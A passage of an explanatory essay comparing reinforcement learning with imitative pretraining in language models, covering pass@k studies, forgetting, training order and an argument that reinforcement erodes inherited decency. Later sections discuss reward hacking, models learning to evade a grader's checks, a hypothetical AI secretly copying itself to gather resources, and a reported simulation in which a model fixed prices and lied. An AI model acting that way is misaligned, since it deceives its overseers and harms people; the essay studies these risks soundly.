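Zhu and colleagues also cite a report that very simple changes, called rank-1 updates, can match ordinary reinforcement. A rank-1 update builds the change to a whole matrix from one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that means choosing 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement produces updates of nearly full rank. The two findings may be compatible, because rank counts every independent direction of change, however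 slight, and a few directions could still produce most of the improvement.

The weights are therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed, as the sharp fall in invalid tool calls by *K2-Horizon*'s office-work specialist shows. A change in what a model values could be just as hard to detect with these measures.

### Base models with many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

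pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model fixes each of two bugs in 2 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement, it fixes the first bug in 90 per cent of attempts and never fixes the second, so its average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model has a 99 per cent chance of fixing each bug at least once, while the trained model can fix only the first. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

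In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights. In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

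Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in code, where it is hard to pass every test by guessing. The trained models' less varied answers weren't the whole explanation either, because sampling those models more randomly didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 lowered pass@128, though the effect of such a weak penalty is little evidence of what a strong one would do.

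Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce the reasoning that reinforcement makes more common. Their most direct evidence is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. A model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. At least in these tests, imitation added new abilities, while reinforcement mostly made existing ones more reliable.

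### ProRL and longer training

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, concludes instead that reinforcement can give a model new abilities. Its 1.5-billion-weight model went through more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Afterwards it solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. A commenter on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* argues that other studies used too little reinforcement, or let the model's answers become so uniform that it stopped exploring.

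Longer training also seems to change more of a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues found that only 36 and 38 per cent of the weights stayed the same in the two ProRL models, the lowest figures for any reinforcement run they examined. In three shorter runs from the same starting model, 46 to 54 per cent stayed the same, though the training data also differed.

However, the starting model had already learned to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement, so it was not a base model. Failing a few hundred times also doesn't prove that a model could never succeed. Byrnes imagines a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will finish about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If reinforcement raises that rate to 95 per cent, the model will finish about 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes would not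 call this a genuinely new solution, because the model could already take every step.

Whether reinforcement gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do is partly a dispute about words. Someone who uses the model for a task will reasonably say that it has gained an ability, while someone who studies its reasoning may say that it has become more reliable. Reinforcement can create abilities in other systems, as when AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without seeing a human game. It is still unclear how much of this kind of learning happens when reinforcement starts from a language model.

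### Controlled tests of when reinforcement adds ability

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows exactly what its pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-weight model on artificial arithmetic stories. Pretraining included problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then used reinforcement on problems from one of several ranges of difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

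On problems as easy as those in pretraining, reinforcement raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But reinforcement on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems of up to 20 operations, by as much as 42 percentage points. Starting with the hardest problems worked less well, presumably because the model had too few successes to reinforce.

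The model also needed some earlier experience with a story's setting. If it had learned long calculations about animals in a zoo but almost nothing about teachers in a school, reinforcement did not carry its skills over to the school. The skills did carry over when school stories made up at least 1 per cent of pretraining, even though those stories had only two operations each. Mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations also helped. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement gave results 10.8 points better on the hardest problems than reinforcement alone.

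These results could explain why Yue and colleagues' findings differ from ProRL's. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks resemble a lot of pretraining text, so reinforcement may add little to a model's performance on them. ProRL's largest gains may have come from puzzles that the starting model had rarely seen. But a tiny model trained on one kind of problem can't show how often either situation arises in a large model trained on much of the web.

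Reinforcement can also fail when a model knows every step of a task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on tasks that combine simple operations. Some could carry out each operation reliably but did not improve under reinforcement, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement then produced large gains. Similarly, in Byrnes's 20-step example, a model that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts would get no reward to learn from. It would first need easier versions of the task, partial rewards or examples to imitate.

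### Pretraining and reinforcement in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement in chess models, testing 36 combinations. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the moves in human games. The models then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the researchers trained models of four of these sizes by reinforcement on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

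The formula that fitted the results was

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute used for reinforcement. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The first term gives the score when C equals C_ref, which is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement compute, which grows with the amount of pretraining.

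Suppose, using invented numbers, that f is 0.60 and g is 0.08. The model scores 52 per cent with 10¹⁹ operations of reinforcement and 60 per cent with 10²⁰, a gain of 8 points. A model with more pretraining might have an f of 0.70 and a g of 0.10, so the same increase in reinforcement would raise its score from 60 to 70 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The extra 2 points depend on both pretraining and reinforcement, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between the two kinds of training.

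For the model with 20 million weights, the share of compute for reinforcement that gave the highest pass@1 rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. The researchers also used the formula to simulate 13 model sizes, from 20 million to 2 billion weights. The best share rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million weights to 28 per cent at 680 million. But reinforcement hardly improved pass@16 in the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

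Shen and colleagues also found that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. They describe some of the correct moves as nearly absent before reinforcement. However, a move with a probability of 4 per cent would almost certainly turn up in 256 attempts, so the finding is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than that description suggests. Rare moves become a serious obstacle when a puzzle needs several of them. If it needs three moves at 4 per cent each, the chance of at least one full solution in 256 attempts is only about 1.6 per cent.

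The formula applies only while scores are still rising steadily, and there are far fewer possible moves in chess than sentences in language. But the researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights that they trained on mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after reinforcement and improved faster.

### Learning when to use a reasoning step

If reinforcement mostly improves the use of existing abilities, it should be possible to get a base model to reason better without changing its weights. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this with nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a "thinking" model that developers had trained from it to write out long reasoning before answering.

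The researchers sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity. The categories were meant to capture kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, the researchers found a pattern of activity that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning. The base model then wrote an answer by itself, except where the thinking model would have chosen a different next token. At those points, the thinking model's activity determined which pattern to add to the base model's activity.

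For the four thinking models that had learned by reinforcement, adding the patterns to the base model closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the thinking model. One base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems by itself, 95.5 with the added patterns, and 97.2 after reinforcement. On harder problems, the method closed about 60 per cent of the gap for that model. It intervened on roughly 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, it closed only 11 per cent of the gap on average.

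Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has, while imitating another model can add new ones. Random patterns made the base model worse, so the particular patterns mattered. But the thinking model determined when they were used throughout, and the researchers had fitted the patterns to its output. The method's failure with the imitating models might also mean that it missed the right patterns, rather than that those models had learned new kinds of reasoning.

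The experiment tested only mathematics, on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The ninth thinking model, QwQ-32B, had learned first from examples and then by reinforcement, as many commercial models do. The method closed only about 20 per cent of its gap, so the 76 per cent figure may not apply to models with mixed training.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary instruction-following models. Three reasoning behaviours were much more common in the thinking models at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, while differences in other behaviours shrank as the models grew. This fits the idea that training changes how often a model uses certain steps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement from those of supervised fine-tuning.

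### Bits of selection

Byrnes proposes putting pretraining and reinforcement on a single scale by asking how much each raises the probability of success. Each doubling counts as one bit of selection:

bits = log₂ (probability after ÷ probability before)

In his invented example, an untrained model has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of completing a task. Imitative learning raises it to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement then raises it to 90 per cent. The first increase is log₂(10⁹⁷), or 322 bits, and the second is log₂(900), or about 10 bits, so imitation accounts for 97 per cent of the total. These bits measure the effect on success at one task, unlike the bits in Ord's comparison, which measure the information in the training signal.

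One objection is that the last ten bits can determine whether a program is useful in practice. A program that works once in a thousand attempts is useless for most purposes, as is one that works once in 10¹⁰⁰. Measuring in bits understates practical gains even more when success rates are already high. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.15 bits, but it cuts failures from one in 10 to one in 1,000. On a task with 20 such steps, it raises the chance of finishing from 12 to 98 per cent. Byrnes agrees that the last ten bits matter a great deal in practice.

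The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because they also depend on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the probability of getting 20 particular tokens right by choosing at random. If the task needed 2,000 particular tokens, the probability would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and imitation would be credited with about 33,000 bits for raising it to the same 0.1 per cent. Reinforcement's share would fall from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, even though its effect was the same.

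### Readable reasoning

The text that models write while they reason is a further, indirect sign of how much imitation remains. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favour readable reasoning, so one might expect a model that had learned mostly from such rewards to drift towards strings of tokens that meant nothing to people. The reasoning of current models can be odd, but most of it is still recognisably human language. Byrnes takes this as evidence that reinforcement has not completely transformed these models.

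A model's writing could stay readable for other reasons, such as a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning on readable examples. Human language may also be a good medium for reasoning. A readable sentence can leave out most of the computation behind it, so a model could develop new ways of choosing its next step while still writing in English. Byrnes replies with the example of a teenager who takes her first course in number theory and becomes a research mathematician. Her younger self wouldn't be able to understand her later notes, even the parts written in words. On this comparison, a total transformation seems less likely, but what a model does with familiar ideas could still change greatly.

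### The measures compared

The ability studies above used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the most sceptical results come from reinforcement runs in early 2025. None of the studies tested a leading commercial model of late 2026, and developers now use much more reinforcement. If ProRL's results hold more generally, longer runs change more of the weights and may add more abilities.

| Measure | What it compares | Answer | What it misses |
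|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left unchanged (Mukherjee and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues) | Stored weights before and after training | Reinforcement changes fewer weights than fine-tuning on outside text | Small changes lost in rounding, and the effect on behaviour |
| Rotation of main directions (Zhu and colleagues) | The strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after | Reinforcement turns them only slightly | Small changes that matter a great deal |
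| pass@k (Yue and colleagues; ProRL) | Success with one attempt and with many | Mostly greater reliability in the first study, some new abilities in the second | Solutions too rare to appear in the sample |
| Artificial arithmetic (Zhang and colleagues) | Reinforcement on problems nearer to or further from pretraining | New ability on problems just beyond pretraining | How often large models face such problems |
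| Chess formula (Shen and colleagues) | Different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement | More pretraining makes reinforcement more effective | Tasks unlike chess, and models near their maximum score |
| Added reasoning patterns (Venhoff and colleagues) | A steered base model and a thinking model | Reinforcement mainly teaches when to use existing steps | Skills outside mathematics, and models with mixed training |
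| Bits of selection (Byrnes) | Probability of success after each stage | Nearly all the selection comes from imitation | The practical value of the last few bits |
| Readable reasoning (Byrnes) | A model's reasoning text and human language | Much imitation remains | Computation that the text leaves out |

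## Alternating and sequential training

Two learners could get the same amounts of predictive training and reward and still turn out differently because the order differed. People watch, act and receive rewards throughout life, often within the same minute. Developers usually do nearly all of a language model's predictive training before they train it with rewards. Measuring the share of compute or information that comes from each kind of training doesn't capture this difference.

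### Listening before training and between sessions

In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024), Schmid, Haziq and colleagues varied the order of training and passive listening while keeping the amount of listening similar. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a fifth-of-a-second sweep of sound. It got a drop of water if it went left after a rising sweep or right after a falling one. One group of mice only trained on this task. A second group also heard about 3,600 sweeps a day in their home cages, usually a few hours after training, without water rewards. A third group heard a similar total number of sweeps before the main training began.

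Both groups with extra listening learned faster than the group without it, and they did not differ significantly. They were also better at sorting four intermediate sweeps that they had heard at home but never trained on. After three more weeks of practice, the group without extra listening had caught up. Exposure changed the speed of learning but not the final performance, as it did in the mice that saw pictures in virtual corridors before their training.

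The similar results of the second and third groups surprised the researchers because the mice in the mixed group had heard far fewer sweeps early in training. A few days of listening between training sessions seemed to help as much as the whole course of listening beforehand. However, the main comparison excluded nine slow learners, which left only 17 mice, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the two schedules.

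Schmid and colleagues then looked for a neural network that would behave like the mice. A one-layer network gained nothing from exposure to the sounds before training. It could find the boundary between the two kinds of sweep, but without feedback it was as likely as not to swap left and right. Adding an earlier layer that learned only from the sounds solved this problem, but then exposure before training helped more than exposure between sessions. The network that matched the mice had an earlier layer that learned from both the sounds and the feedback.

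In that network, the weight changes from listening and from practice pointed in more similar directions when the two alternated. If each kind of learning moves the weights by one unit in total, the combined movement is about 1.4 units long when the two movements are at right angles and about 1.7 when they are 60 degrees apart. Alternation could therefore make the same amount of listening more effective. This could explain the mice's results, but the researchers recorded only behaviour, so they did not test it in mouse brains. The networks also learned from correct labels, not from rewards, though the two are nearly equivalent when there are only two ports.

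### Forgetting and replay

Order matters more when new learning damages what the learner already knows. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel". They then learned a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" and "banana". Once they knew the second list well, they could still recall more than half of the first. A simple neural network that learned the lists in the same order lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

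Mixing old material with new largely prevents new learning from damaging old knowledge. McClelland and colleagues took a network already trained on facts about plants and animals and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the new facts, the network learned them quickly, but it began to answer that other animals, and to some extent plants, could swim but not fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, the network learned more slowly, but its other answers hardly got worse.

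They propose that the brain solves the problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new event quickly. It then reactivates the memory in the neocortex many times, between other experiences, and each repetition changes the cortical connections a little. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas can erase recent memories while sparing old ones. In two experiments, rats that received such damage within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats that received it later did much better, apparently because their memories had become less dependent on the hippocampus.

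Replay over-represents some experiences. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, their 2016 update of the theory, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland cite evidence that the hippocampus replays rewarding events more often. They suggest that it also gives extra weight to surprising or emotional events. In their example, a child who has met many friendly dogs meets an aggressive one, and replay could give that meeting far more influence on her idea of dogs than its share of her experience would. Reward may therefore affect what the cortex rehearses long after the event, and the replayed memories that protect old learning from new are a biased sample of a person's experience.

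Developers can imitate replay by training on old data again. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, RLHF made the model worse at several standard language tests. The researchers then combined the reinforcement updates with next-token updates on pretraining text, which greatly reduced these declines and worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

### Why reinforcement forgets less than fine-tuning

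Reinforcement causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even without replay. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, some by SFT and others by reinforcement without a KL penalty. They then tested the copies on unrelated abilities, including common sense, coding and avoiding popular falsehoods. Among copies equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while those trained by SFT lost much more.

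The proposed explanation is that many different models can solve a new task, and reinforcement tends to find one close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It answered with a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the handwritten one counted as correct.

Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the starting network answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with 0.2, 9 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1. If training simply removes the odd answers, the network gets full marks with probabilities of 0.71 for 4 and 0.29 for 8, at a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting network. If an SFT dataset happens to label every even picture 8, the network also gets full marks by always answering 8 for this picture, but at a divergence of 1.61.

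In this toy task, the KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whether the network learned by SFT or by reinforcement. Averaging over the trained model's answers instead gave 93 per cent. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. Lambert quotes the 96 per cent figure, but the figure for the language models was 71 per cent.

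The protection against forgetting seems to come from on-policy training, in which the model keeps learning from its own current output, rather than from reward itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the starting network's own output, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement. Training a language model to imitate only the correct answers among its own fresh samples preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but used a fixed dataset did no better than SFT.

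In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on a number puzzle. SFT on a larger model's answers raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering the other scores. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons.

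They also found that the samples have to be fairly recent. A model that imitated correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a lot, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

The link with KL divergence was weaker here, with a correlation of 0.52, and plain SFT sometimes moved a model further than SFT on the model's own answers did, yet caused no more forgetting. In a simulation, reinforcement also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully successful model closest to the starting model. That closest model would preserve the ratio between equally rewarded answers, but the rich-get-richer effect that Sinha and colleagues describe changes it. Reinforcement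 therefore tends to find nearby solutions but isn't guaranteed to.

### Reinforcement during pretraining

If reinforcement does so little damage, developers might not need to leave it until the end of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on mathematics problems using reinforcement, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement.

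Reinforcement already worked on a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 2 to about 18 per cent with one attempt per problem. For copies with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed solely because of their random seed, and the reported scores come from runs that succeeded. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement, although the model never saw a worked solution.

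Reinforcement alone still did worse on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement much more than making the model four times as large. So the content of pretraining affected what reinforcement could achieve afterward.

SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement left them almost unchanged. Reinforcement raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts when applied directly to the pretrained copies, but slightly lowered it when applied after SFT.

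Bansal and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes the narrowing that other researchers have attributed to the reinforcement that follows it. That inference seems too strong, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in base models that went through reinforcement without SFT first, and they allowed many more attempts than Bansal and colleagues did.

These experiments show how soon reinforcement can begin, but not what happens when a model returns to pretraining afterwards. Each reinforcement run branched off the main run, and the researchers did not resume pretraining from the end of any branch. The closest they came to a mixed schedule was averaging a reinforcement update and an SFT update at every step. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best results with 32 attempts, but with a single attempt it did worse than either reinforcement or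 SFT alone. It also preserved the model's general abilities. Methods that reward a model for better predictions of text combine the two kinds of learning even more closely.

### Childhood and current training pipelines

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast this kind of training with how children learn. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions, and she switches between these by herself. To imitate a complex skill, she probably has to alternate between watching and practising, because she must work out which of her own movements would produce what she saw. Engineers decide when a language model does each kind of learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. A model can still use what it reads during a conversation, but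 this doesn't normally change its weights.

Childhood is also an uneven mixture of predictive learning and reinforcement. Young babies can do little to the world, so they learn a lot by watching and listening. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages. This looks a little like pretraining, except that babies also act from the start. For instance, they babble in ways that don't at first resemble the speech around them.

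Newer language models also depart from the older sequence of one long phase of prediction followed by one of RLHF. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a small set of examples, then reinforcement on reasoning tasks. It then went through SFT on other data and selected outputs from the reinforced model, followed by more reinforcement, which included rewards for helpful and harmless answers. Training ended with SFT for the largest *K2-Horizon* model and with distillation for *Instella-MoE*. Cursor mixes imitation into the reinforcement stage.

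A current model may therefore alternate between imitation and reward several times, and its last stage may not be reinforcement. But much of the text in the later rounds of imitation comes from language models, and developers choose it for particular tasks, so these rounds don't return the model to the broad range of human writing used in pretraining.

### The last-stage hypothesis

Suppose the six-year-old who owned up to breaking a plate later discovers that blaming the dog saves her from a scolding. Each success makes her more likely to lie again. But in the same weeks, she hears her grandmother admit to burning the toast and sees how hurt a friend is by someone else's lie. These experiences may keep restoring the honesty that reward weakens. A language model that earns rewards for rewriting tests has no such social influences, and if reinforcement is the last stage of its training, nothing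 afterwards corrects the effects.

None of the studies above tested this hypothesis. To illustrate it, suppose the girl starts with a 50 per cent chance of owning up. Each week of observing honest people closes a fifth of the gap between her current chance and 100 per cent, and each week of successful lying cuts her chance by a fifth. She has ten weeks of each.

| Order | Chance of owning up at the end |
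|---|---|
| Ten weeks of observation, then ten of rewarded lying | 10% |
| Alternate weeks, ending with rewarded lying | 45% |
| Ten weeks of rewarded lying, then ten of observation | 90% |

Every row has the same ratio of observation to reward. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each kind of learning directly undoes the other.

The studies of forgetting give some reason to doubt that assumption, since reinforcement left most of what a model had learned intact. Chen and colleagues even tested two sets of safety prompts, although their reported average combines these with mathematics and general knowledge, so it could hide a small change in how the model handles harmful requests. But these experiments measured side effects on abilities that the reward neither favoured nor opposed. In a reward hack, the dishonest answer itself earns the reward, so reinforcement's tendency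 to find nearby solutions may offer little protection, and a model could lose its honesty about tests while keeping its general knowledge.

The human half of the hypothesis is also uncertain. On Byrnes's account, watching honest people would do little to make the girl more honest unless she admired them or wanted their approval. If she spent her time with swindlers, her social life would renew the wrong habits, and her hippocampus might replay her successful lies more often than her grandmother's confession. Renewal could work better in a language model than in a person, since learning to predict honest text directly makes the model more likely to write it. Ending training with reinforcement need not be harmful either. DeepSeek-R1's final stage, for example, included rewards for harmless answers.

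Researchers could test the language-model half of the comparison by training four copies of one base model on the same coding tasks, some of which allow cheating. Every copy would get the same amounts of reinforcement and extra human writing. Three copies would get writing about how people treat each other, one before reinforcement, one after it, and one in small batches that alternate with reinforcement. The fourth would alternate reinforcement with writing about geology, to check whether the social content matters or whether any human text would keep the model close to its starting point.

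The researchers would then compare the copies' honesty in situations unrelated to code. They would also need to compare coding skill, because the extra text might protect honesty only by making reinforcement less effective. If the first three copies turned out alike, the order of training would matter little in this setting. If the copy that got the text last was the most honest, a short further round of reinforcement would help show whether the text had removed the habit of cheating or only hidden it. A hidden habit should return much faster than it first developed.

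## The argument that more reinforcement dilutes inherited values

The order of training stages matters for a model's values only if reinforcement can erode those values. Byrnes has made the fullest case that it can. He thinks current language models are fairly nice because they imitate people, and that reinforcement for completing tasks gradually dilutes the niceness.

### Imitation, consequentialism and ruthlessness

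In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes observes that random actions would almost never build a successful company or produce a new scientific theory. If an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, did such things, something would have to explain how it found the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks the only realistic explanations are imitation of skilled people and consequentialism, which here means preferring certain futures and searching for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning tends to produce consequentialism.

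Byrnes expects such a search to be ruthless by default, because it favours any action that works. A system with the goal of making someone happy might drug them by force, and a penalty for lying might teach it only to avoid getting caught. Programmers saw harmless versions of this long before chatbots. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

The same essay uses three pie charts, which Byrnes calls oversimplified, to show the effect on a language model. After pretraining, some of the model's behaviour is nice and stays nice. A much smaller slice is nice only until there is a good opportunity for betrayal, and the rest is incoherent or bad-tempered. RLHF removes most of the bad-tempered slice, but human raters can't tell the two nice kinds apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR then rewards success by any means, and the treacherous slice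 grows while the others shrink. Byrnes suggests thinking of this as an "exchange rate" at which developers give up decency for competence.

The argument has four premises:

1. Imitating human text gives a model broadly human dispositions.
2. Reinforcement favours whatever scores well, with no regard for those dispositions.
3. The effect of reinforcement on dispositions grows with its share of training.
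4. Nothing else restores the dispositions as fast as reinforcement erodes them.

### The dispositions in human text

Human text contains much cruelty, and many of the AIs in it are fictional machines that turn on their makers. *The persona selection model* names the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AIs behaving badly or well to the pretraining text and found that the resulting assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. A model can therefore inherit bad values from its pretraining text, and developers can change what it inherits before they use any reward.

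Byrnes accepts that human behaviour has its problems, and that a model may generalise from text in ways no person would. But he replies that kindness in ordinary text is seldom part of a plot, so a model that continues text faithfully will seldom be plotting either. That seems right, and it is enough for the argument, which requires only that imitation produces better dispositions than reward for success does. Where the inherited values are bad, though, diluting them could be an improvement.

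It can also be hard to tell an inherited vice from a reinforced one. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Businesspeople have done both, so the model could have learned this behaviour from text, but rewards for getting results could equally have encouraged it.

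### When reward favours ruthlessness

As in the bug-fixing example, reward does not select against decency if the decent and ruthless ways of doing a task score the same. If ruthlessness scores better on some tasks, how quickly reinforcement spreads it depends on how common those tasks are. Suppose that after RLHF, decent dispositions outnumber ruthless ones by 20 to 1, and that each round of reinforcement multiplies the number of each kind by its success rate. If decent dispositions succeed at 50 per cent of tasks and ruthless ones at 55 per cent, ruthless dispositions become more common after 32 rounds. If they have that five-point advantage on only one task in 100, it takes about 3,000 rounds.

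Byrnes notes that early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating. He expects developers to fix these bugs but doubts that they can entirely remove the advantage of lying and cheating. He argues that whatever an AI is trying to do, it could probably do better by secretly copying itself across the internet and gathering resources. This is a weaker argument about training than it looks, because few training environments let a model do that, and reward can't reinforce an action that never occurs. The model would have to learn ruthlessness from smaller opportunities and then apply it to larger ones.

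Developers can also reward honesty directly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0, an undetected lie scores 0.2, and a lie that the grader catches scores −1. If the grader catches one lie in five, a model that always lies averages −0.04, so honesty does better. But if half the answers are short and half are long, the grader might catch 40 per cent of the lies in short answers and none in long ones. It would still catch one in five of a constant liar's lies, but a model that lied only in long answers would average 0.1 and beat the honest model. Reward would then favour a model that avoids getting caught, as Byrnes predicts. Whether training finds this policy depends on how well the model can identify where the grader is weak, and a more capable model will presumably be better at that.

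### Share and influence

The premise that the effect of reinforcement grows with its share is hard to assess without a measure of the share. Byrnes's July 2026 essay on imitative learning, which gave the estimate that reinforcement supplies 0.01 per cent of the information, also says that this amount is already enough to cause obvious problems with ruthlessness. Byrnes considers that a bad sign for models that will get more reinforcement. If both statements are right, the influence of reinforcement is far out of proportion to the information it supplies, so the trend in one is a poor guide to the other. The harm might keep growing, or it might mostly come early and then level off.

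Compute can also overstate the effect of reinforcement on a model's values, since using a large share of it on mathematics problems that offer no way to cheat might hardly affect the model's honesty.

Stronger optimisation can also stop a model from being useful before it makes the model ruthless. When developers optimise a language model too strongly against a reward model trained on human ratings, it produces nonsense that happens to score well, such as Byrnes's example of the word "bean" repeated over and over. Byrnes agrees that this is harmless, and that RLHF works because it only nudges the model. He worries about reinforcement that makes a system better at carrying out plans, which RLHF mostly doesn't do.

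One of Byrnes's readers doubted that anyone could predict what the mixture would be like. Heavy reinforcement might produce a ruthless agent with some leftover human habits, or an enthusiastic, human-like character with ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection. The second would presumably be easier to correct, but both could get the same score on a single scale from human to ruthless.

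### Training as evidence about a character

Developers train character directly as well as rewarding success at tasks, and the persona selection model suggests why a little character training might have a large effect. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training provides evidence about the Assistant character, so rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it.

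Suppose the language model starts with the probabilities in the second column below for what the Assistant is like. A conscientious assistant would write insecure code without being asked 1 per cent of the time, a careless one 30 per cent and a malicious one 50 per cent. If all three would write it equally often on request, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Character | Before training | After insecure code nobody requested | After insecure code the user requested |
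|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 21% | 90% |
| Careless | 8% | 56% | 8% |
| Malicious | 2% | 23% | 2% |

Real training changes a model in much smaller steps, but the example shows why the same code can have such different effects. Inoculation prompting means changing the request so that bad behaviour no longer reflects badly on the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

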